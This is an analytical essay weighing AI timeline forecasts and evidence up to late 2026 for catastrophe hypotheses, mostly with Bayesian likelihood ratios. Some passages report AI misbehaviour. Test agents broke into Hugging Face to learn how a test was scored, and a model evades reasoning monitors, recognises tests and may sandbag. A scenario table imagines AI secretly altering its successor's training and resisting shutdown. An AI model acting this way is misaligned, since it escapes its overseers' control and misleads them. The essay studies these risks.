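Kokotajlo has also expected some events later than they happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the following five years. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is impressed by how much Kokotajlo got right,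 but he is not an independent judge because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with him.

### Medians that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published how their median dates for AGI have changed. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table's entries up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

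| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are rough. Lifland inferred the 2070 date from Kokotajlo's Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance by 2040, and Kokotajlo gave dates for different milestones over the years. The largest changes were towards earlier dates. During 2025 both men moved their forecasts later, partly because they corrected their model and saw evidence that AI was speeding up programmers less than they had thought. In April 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again because METR's measurements were rising faster than they had expected and Kokotajlo was impressed by the AI model Claude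 Opus 4.6.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the wait shrank from over four years to about two and a half. This doesn't fit the common joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. In the following year, though, his median moved later by almost three and a half years.

Such large moves are unsurprising because the models are very sensitive to their inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether progress on METR's measure speeds up over time, could alone move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The August update added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as some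 reason for confidence, but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the authors admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The August update also changed the question. Its forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had not been clear about this before, and some of them had assumed the opposite. Part of any change from the earlier forecasts could therefore come from the new condition.

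In late 2026, more people moved their forecasts earlier. Jack Clark had thought that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2028, but NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now thinks 2027 is more likely. Zvi agrees with the direction of the recent changes, but suspects many people are only now accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

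Some large errors pushed forecasts towards later dates. One was in Ajeya Cotra's model, which Open Philanthropy used alongside Davidson's prior. According to Alexander's review, which commenters on the AI Futures Project's grading quote, Cotra forecast spending and the price of computing fairly well but assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year. The later figure was about 200%. Over four years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by almost 3, and 200% growth multiplies it by 81. Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from one study of an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and had then rounded it down.

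### The older record

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions made since 1950 about when AI would match human thinking. The predicted dates varied enormously, and experts often differed by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, most of them made before interest in AI collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s. All 15 gave early dates, but only predictions with early dates could have failed by then.

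Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about these predictions. The first is that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death, which gives the theory little support. The second theory, that people put AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, had more support. About 36% of the predictions were 16 to 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This matters because someone who always says "twenty years" is not responding to evidence. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* likewise treats the similarity of old and new predictions as weak evidence that new ones pay little attention to what has happened since.

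Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

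| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The samples behind this table are small, but people who work on AGI seem to expect it considerably sooner than other AI researchers do. They may choose the work because they already think AGI is close, learn something from the work that others don't know, or come to share their colleagues' beliefs. The table can't separate these explanations.

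### Predictions of catastrophe itself

Nearly all of this record concerns the arrival of powerful AI or steps toward it. None of the dated forecasts of catastrophe from the XPT, Carlsmith, Hinton, Hubinger or Jurkovic has reached its deadline. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. That forecast is also still open, and it may be hard to score even in 2030, because people might pass such a point without noticing.

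Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the forecast with the nearest deadline. Zvi reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2027, that will count against his view, but how much depends on the probability he attached to "potential". Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027 has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly falsify it by the middle of that year, but noted that some of the company's statements sound more confident than others.

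Sceptics have made dated predictions as well. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened, beyond the hype-driven scares already familiar in 2025, and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The word "meaningfully" is vague, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether the second prediction came true.

No cases have been resolved yet, so nobody can say whether people who predict an AI catastrophe are usually right or wrong. Failed predictions of AGI are a poor substitute because they show that some people expected the technology too soon, which lowers confidence in their dates but is little evidence of how dangerous AGI will be when it comes.

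### Pressures towards urgency

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, gives the fullest account of how a field could come to overstate a danger. Sempere first argues that people who find the case for AI risk absurd usually move on to something else, while those who find it convincing may work on it for years. The arguments for the risk therefore get far more attention and improvement than the arguments against it. A newcomer who compares the two will find the arguments for the risk stronger, even if everyone is honest and the risk is small.

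Sempere also describes social pressure. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, tend to become more worried, and he suspects that their new friends treat short timelines as a sign of being rational. He quotes a co-founder of an organisation that ran reasoning workshops there, who said part of the hidden aim was to frighten participants about AI. This is testimony about a few groups, mostly from before 2020, and Sempere says it may not apply more widely. He takes the danger seriously himself, and puts the chance of doom at about 10%.

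In mid-2024, Lifland moved his median forecast from 2038 to 2035. He thinks this was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

Newspapers can make a forecast look more urgent and more certain than it was. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timing in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely single year. The most likely year usually comes before the median when a distribution rises quickly and then has a long tail. Several newspapers implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. They then compared the median from the authors' new model with the old most likely year, which exaggerated how much later the forecast had become. Some also presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's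 opinion. In late 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* saying they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive.

People often allege that donors and readers reward alarm. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it shifts anyone's probability estimates. A more common fault is arguing as if a pressure had no limit. Competition gives AI companies a reason to hurry, but they may not go as fast as they can, because lawsuits, unhappy customers and frightened employees give them reasons to slow down.

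### Pressures towards delay

There is also pressure against predicting an early catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one may sound like a crank, while a sceptic can look sober without studying the subject. Companies that want to avoid regulation have an interest in keeping people calm, although a company raising money may benefit from claims that its technology is about to change the world. As with the rewards for alarm, these motives are mostly alleged and not measured.

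The evidence that forecasters anchor on slow change is somewhat better. The superforecasters' low probabilities for the AI results, the survey's revenue forecasts and Cotra's figure for algorithms all fit that explanation. But the evidence is mixed. Forecasts that extended past trends did well over the XPT's 38 questions, and we can't tell from a few large errors on AI what caused them.

People can also go wrong by trying to correct for someone else's bias. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people had gone into AI safety because they already expected AGI soon, so he discounted their dates and settled on 2060. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU" and moved his date to 2050. By April 2025 it was 2031. If his later dates are closer to the truth, the people he discounted were more accurate than he was. A sceptic could reply that he has since joined the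 AI safety community, so his later dates may share its bias.

Both kinds of selection affect estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 times as fast, but the AI Futures Project thinks those employees probably overestimate the benefit. Kokotajlo settled on 2, a figure based as much on his judgement of the size of the two biases as on measurement.

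He trusted the growth in the survey figures more, because if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, their answers still show roughly how fast the benefit is growing. But the first survey covered only some of the Anthropic employees who used its coding tool most, so the two groups surveyed may not be comparable.

### Why a motive does not refute a forecast

Sempere concedes that, despite his argument, someone who gains from alarm may still be right. Defenders of evolution have also produced long lists of answers to common objections, and evolution is true. Selection among arguments is a reason to give less weight to one side's apparent lead in the debate, but not to believe the other side.

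The likelihood ratio shows how much to discount a warning from a forecaster who may be biased. Suppose an organisation that lives on donations has a 90% chance of announcing that danger is near if it is near, and an 80% chance if it is not. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, so it is almost worthless as evidence. It would count against early danger only if the organisation were more likely to raise the alarm when danger was far off. The organisation's data and arguments can be good even when its opinion carries no weight, and other people can check them.

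A statement against someone's interest is much stronger evidence. If the same organisation announced that danger was far off, the ratio would be 0.10/0.20, which halves the odds on early danger. The same reasoning applies when a company that profits when people are unworried warns about its own product. In 2025, after they became known for a scenario with 2027 in its title, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians to later dates. That makes it harder to dismiss their move in 2026 back towards early dates as loyalty to the title, although it doesn't show that the new dates are right.

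## What does the evidence up to late 2026 say about each hypothesis?

The near-term hypothesis is that AI will soon take over the research that produces better AI, and that the resulting AI will escape human control. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is highly relevant to the first prediction but only slightly relevant to the second.

Readers can avoid counting this evidence twice by adding it to what they believed at the end of 2024. The record needs four columns: a near-term catastrophe, AI that arrives early and causes harm slowly, AI that arrives late and causes a catastrophe, and no catastrophe. The last column includes the possibility that AI arrives early and is safe, which predicts the same progress as the near-term hypothesis.

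### Longer tasks and higher scores

By May 2026 the best models could complete tasks too long for METR to measure reliably. METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks whose success a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

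The models did much worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which works well for code and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

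The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has also risen steadily. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software engineering alone, which matters more for automating AI research, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster, so these figures show rapid progress but no dramatic acceleration.

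People who expected transformative AI by the mid-2030s would have predicted that both trends would continue. Those who expected it much later would have thought a slowdown more likely, but they could also have predicted that AI would score well on checkable tasks and still show poor judgement.

### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Anthropic's figures suggest that its AI model Claude rapidly took on more of the company's research in 2026. Claude led almost none of the work of building a new model at the start of the year, 3% by March and 26% by August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Leading a quarter of the tasks also need not make research a quarter faster, because the tasks that people still lead may limit how fast research goes.

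Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that reaching it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but it was less sure in the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

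METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff members. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration.

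On 10 November, Anthropic changed a filing to the American stock market regulator to treat the threshold as already met. Eight days earlier, it had warned only that it might be getting close, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports. The change supersedes the August statement, but because the threshold also covers expected acceleration, the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic has measured a sustained doubling. It also doesn't show that Claude can improve itself without people.

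The factor of two is open to doubt. Reasonable choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets only 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic trailed OpenAI on the index before 2026, so part of its faster growth may be catching up. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, and an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate improvement, as METR warns in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

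METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Both can be right if Anthropic spent the money on experiments, staff or other things besides training, but then AI's own share would be smaller than METR's 80%. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

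### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If METR's figure is right, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra reasons that models improve through both computing power and better methods. If computing power supplied a third to a half of the earlier growth and has not sped up, better methods must be arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total growth to have doubled. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must be multiplied by the square of the gain in methods. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a gain of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

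Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times. Anthropic staff similarly reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but the agreement adds little because METR considers those polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

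The acceleration surprised even people who expect an early catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% under the most aggressive version of their model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

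A surprising result can still favour the hypothesis under which it was more probable. If the result had a probability of 4% under the near-term hypothesis and 0.5% under the late-arrival hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 8. But a result that everyone considered unlikely may also be a mistake. If there was a 2% chance that METR would wrongly report such a speed-up under either hypothesis, the probabilities of the report are about 5.9% and 2.5%, and the ratio falls to 2.4. More access to the redacted data would therefore be very useful for checking the result.

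### What happens on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who work on early training said they had developed ideas with an agent.

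Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart gives a misleading picture of real work. He calculates that AI reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour for faulty tools and ambiguous requests. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast. After a full tenfold correction, the estimates are still three to four times as long as his.

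Naam also finds that the 80% figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This slow growth is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because researchers choose what to give the agents. If they assign harder work as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own figures. Still, the results on real tasks count against an imminent arrival, because the near-term hypothesis requires AI to do this work, not only pass tests.

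Revenue is a rough measure of how quickly AI is spreading through the economy. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to when it was written. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth speeds up. Revenue is therefore only slight evidence for early arrival. It also fits both an early, slow catastrophe, in which firms hand over more and more work, and ordinary commercial success.

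### Agents that attacked a company to pass a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

This supports one step in Carlsmith's argument. The agents pursued a narrow objective by gaining access to systems outside the test, even though developers had meant to isolate them. But an agent pursuing a good score won't necessarily try to keep power, and it may have no reason to resist shutdown once the test is over. Someone who expects a near-term catastrophe would have been more likely to predict such an attack than someone who expects early, safe AI. Neither should have ruled it out, because weak security and badly designed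 rewards can lead to such an attack even if the agent has no lasting plan.

The attack is much less relevant to slow harm, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen even if every system did as its owner asked. It slightly supports the hypothesis that catastrophe will come late, because it shows that current training can go wrong, but developers who build transformative AI in 2060 may use completely different methods.

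Newer models also make it harder to check for dangerous plans. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI reports, in safety documents quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Zvi writes that, for now, monitors who see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

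Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that can't tell it is being tested passes 20% of the time. A pass then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to about a fifth of what they were. If the dangerous model can usually recognise the test and behave well, it might pass 80% of the time, and a pass would cut the odds only to about five-sixths. Reassuring results from GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same results from an older model.

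Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on some biological tests because it detected that they were tests. He calls this sandbagging, whether or not it was deliberate. OpenAI's own tests showed hardly any progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. The two sets of tests may measure different skills, so the discrepancy is a reason for further testing but doesn't establish deception. Zvi also complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model tends to do what an AI grader would reward instead of what the user asked for. If so, it has a milder form of the fault that METR found in the Hugging Face agents.

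Some evidence is reassuring too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR thinks they may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. AI had also not caused an existential catastrophe by December 2026. Like earlier years without a catastrophe, this is only weak evidence about a hazard that is supposed to start only when AI can do research without people.

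### Why a warning followed by a pause can count for either side

The incidents and the acceleration have led to some restraint. Rediff reports that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to wait 14 days between training a model and using it to train the next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A 60-day wait would be longer than most of the gaps between those dates, so it could slow development considerably, and much more than a 14-day wait would.

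The same article reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, growing faster after the Hugging Face attack.

When companies respond to a warning about AI, people who expect a catastrophe can say that companies act only because the danger is real, while people who expect none can say that societies notice dangers and respond to them. Which hypothesis the evidence favours depends on how likely each makes the warning and the response together. Suppose an alarming incident has an 80% chance of occurring under the near-term hypothesis and a 50% chance if early AI turns out well. If a serious pause then follows 30% of the time in the near-term case and 60% in the other,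 the whole sequence has probabilities of 24% and 30%. The ratio is 0.8, slightly against the near-term hypothesis. If the pause follows 45% of the time in the near-term case, the ratio is 1.2, slightly in that hypothesis's favour.

A warning that nobody acts on is clearer evidence for the near-term hypothesis. With the first set of figures, its probability is 56% under that hypothesis and 20% if early AI turns out well, a ratio of 2.8. By this reasoning, if companies drop a commitment when it becomes expensive, that should increase a reader's concern more than the original incident did.

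A real pause also delays the test of the near-term hypothesis. If companies pause for a year and nothing terrible happens, one side can say the pause prevented a catastrophe and the other that there was never any danger. Independent evaluators could partly settle this by studying the paused model in isolation. Most recent near-term forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so a long pause would make them inapplicable, but a 14-day gap would not.

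### The record filled in

The ratios below are the author's illustrative judgements. Each compares the probability of an observation under a hypothesis with its probability if transformative AI comes late or never and causes no catastrophe. In the last column, the first figure is for early AI that turns out well and the second is for late AI or none. The rows overlap, so each ratio is conditional on the observations in the rows above it.

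| Observation | Bears on | Near-term catastrophe | Early arrival, slow harm | Late arrival | No catastrophe (early / late or never) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task lengths and test scores keep rising | arrival | 1.5–3 | 1.5–3 | 1 | 1.5–3 / 1 |
| Progress at Anthropic about doubles in speed | arrival | 1.5–4 | 1.5–4 | 1 | 1.5–4 / 1 |
| Poor judgement, and short tasks in real work | arrival | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5–0.8 | 1 | 0.5–0.8 / 1 |
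| AI companies' revenue grows faster | arrival | 1–1.3 | 1–1.3 | 1 | 1–1.3 / 1 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | danger | 1.2–2 | 1–1.2 | 1–1.2 | 1 / 1 |
| A leading model becomes harder to monitor | danger | 1.1–1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Low risk from July's models, and monitors could still catch some sabotage | danger | 0.7–1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| No existential catastrophe so far | danger | 0.9–1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
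| Warnings lead to limited restraint | neither clearly | 0.8–1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |

The four rows on arrival multiply to between 1.1 and 12 in favour of early arrival, with a middle estimate of 3.7 (the geometric mean of the two ends). For the near-term hypothesis, the other five rows multiply to between 0.7 and 3.8, with a middle estimate of 1.6. Because the low end is below 1, a reader could reasonably think that the evidence on danger counts slightly against a near-term catastrophe. Hardly any of the evidence helps distinguish slow harm from early AI that turns out well, because none of the observations measures whether people are losing influence over their economies and governments.

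### The same evidence from two starting points

Suppose a concerned reader started with 25% on a near-term catastrophe, 15% on slow harm after an early arrival, 15% on a late catastrophe and 45% on none of these, including 20 points for early AI. A sceptical reader started with 1%, 3%, 6% and 90% on the same four outcomes, with 16 of the 90 points for early AI. Both accept every ratio in the record.

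| Ratios used | Early arrival: concerned | Early arrival: sceptical | Catastrophe at any date: concerned | Catastrophe at any date: sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Low end of every range | 59% | 22% | 52% | 10% |
| Middle | 87% | 49% | 69% | 16% |
| High end of every range | 97% | 78% | 84% | 27% |

The two readers' gap on early arrival shrinks from 40 percentage points to 19 at the high end, but hardly shrinks at the middle. The arrival evidence multiplies both readers' odds by the same number, so the concerned reader's odds are still six times the sceptic's. Their percentages converge only when both get close to 100%. A second, equally strong batch of arrival evidence would bring them to about 95% and 78%.

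With the middle ratios, the gap between the two readers' probabilities of catastrophe *grows* from 45 points to 54. The sceptic assigns most of their new probability of early arrival to futures where AI turns out well, while the concerned reader assigns most of theirs to catastrophe. If AI arrives early, the concerned reader now gives a 74% chance of catastrophe, up from 67%, and the sceptic gives 23%, up from 20%.

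The evidence about AI's abilities affects this second question especially little. The middle ratio for the arrival rows alone multiplies the odds of early arrival by 3.7, but multiplies either reader's odds of catastrophe by only about 1.4. That increase comes entirely from both readers' belief that early AI is more dangerous than late AI or no AI. If someone considers early and late AI equally dangerous and is sure that AI will arrive eventually, news that it is coming sooner changes when a catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is overall.

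### What would count by 2028 and 2030

Lifland and colleagues' methods imply dates that people can check. Simply extrapolating recent progress puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. Anthropic's automation levels point to late 2027, and staff reports of AI's benefit point to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they assume METR's speed-up for November, and a later date if they also assume a smaller speed-up in May. These methods share much of their data, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

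Suppose the chance that a leading company will run its AI research without people by the end of 2028 is 50% under early-arrival hypotheses and 2% under late-arrival ones. If this happens, the sceptical reader's probability of early arrival rises from 49% to 96%. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the concerned reader's probability falls from 87% to 78%.

Forecasts about control need more precise wording. Zvi quotes Lifland's fear that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Others then argued about whether such phrases mean extinction or a gradual loss of influence. Zvi considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. People could pass that point without noticing, so the table below lists events that outsiders could observe.

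| Hypothesis | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term catastrophe | A leading company's research runs for six months without people, and its AI secretly alters the training of its successor to keep its own objectives | AI outside a test copies itself, pays for its own computing power and defeats repeated attempts to shut it down |
| Early arrival, slow harm | AI does most research and obeys its owners, but the share of output paid as wages falls sharply in several rich countries | Governments depend mainly on AI companies for revenue, and elected leaders try to restore people's influence and fail |
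| Late arrival | Anthropic's progress returns to its earlier pace without a deliberate slowdown, and AI still designs no useful tests for METR | People still supply most of the main ideas in AI research, and agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of a few hours |
| No catastrophe | AI runs a company's research, and outside evaluators catch nearly all sabotage in trials that the AI can't distinguish from ordinary work | AI much more capable than people has worked widely for two years, and people can still correct it, replace it and shut it down |

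The row for late arrival can't show whether a later catastrophe will follow, because we would expect much the same observations in 2030 whether AI in 2070 is safe or dangerous. The first entry under no catastrophe also depends on a kind of test that is getting harder to build, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

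## Is an early arrival more dangerous, and should it get more of the effort?

The concerned reader and the sceptical reader both assumed that early AI is more dangerous than late AI. The usual reason is that a later arrival leaves more time for safety research. Extra time also has drawbacks, and whether it helps depends on the dangers people face while they wait.

### Waiting and advancing

State hazard, the danger of living with an existing model, builds up every month, while step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one, does not depend on how long the move takes. Suppose the current model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the step to the next model has a hazard of 0.10. Developers who take the step at once face a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If they wait a year without making the step safer, the hazards add up to 0.22 and the chance is 20%. If a year of research halves the step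 hazard, the total is 0.17 and the chance is 16%, which is still worse than not waiting. But if the current model is ten times safer, at 0.001 a month, the same year of research brings the chance down to 6%. Delay helps only if it reduces the step hazard by more than the state hazard that builds up in the meantime, so it works best while existing models are fairly harmless.

### A year's delay against other dangers

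In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) makes this comparison for humanity as a whole. He treats the creation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than the best humans in practically every field, as a single dangerous step. He guesses that building it in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

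He compares this with the risks that a well-behaved superintelligence could remove, using Toby Ord's estimates. Ord puts the risk per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for natural dangers such as asteroids. These add up to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

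The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delaying AI. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe this century, and gives two broader groups of man-made dangers 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. McAleese combines these three estimates into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese considers these dangers the strongest argument for hurrying, because an aligned superintelligence could help humanity survive them.

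However, the 8% covers a whole century, which is only about 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. A year's delay removes one point, so it still removes about 12 times as much risk as it adds. Hurrying would make sense if the dangerous technologies were about to arrive together, or if safety research were far less useful than McAleese guesses. He thinks a delay of centuries would be unwise, because alignment research will probably bring smaller gains as it goes on.

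The one-point figure is a guess made a few months before ChatGPT's release. McAleese also expects safety research to become more useful as the arrival approaches, because researchers will have a better idea of which techniques the dangerous system will use. An extra year just before the arrival may therefore be worth several extra years long before it.

### What safety research buys during a takeoff

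Gan models this last stretch, the eighteen months from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top experts, but not the calendar date on which it begins. The hazard in any month is

(h + k × v) × exp(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, v is the pace at which capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained on one model protects against all later ones, and every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the laboratory's usual level adds 0.086, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

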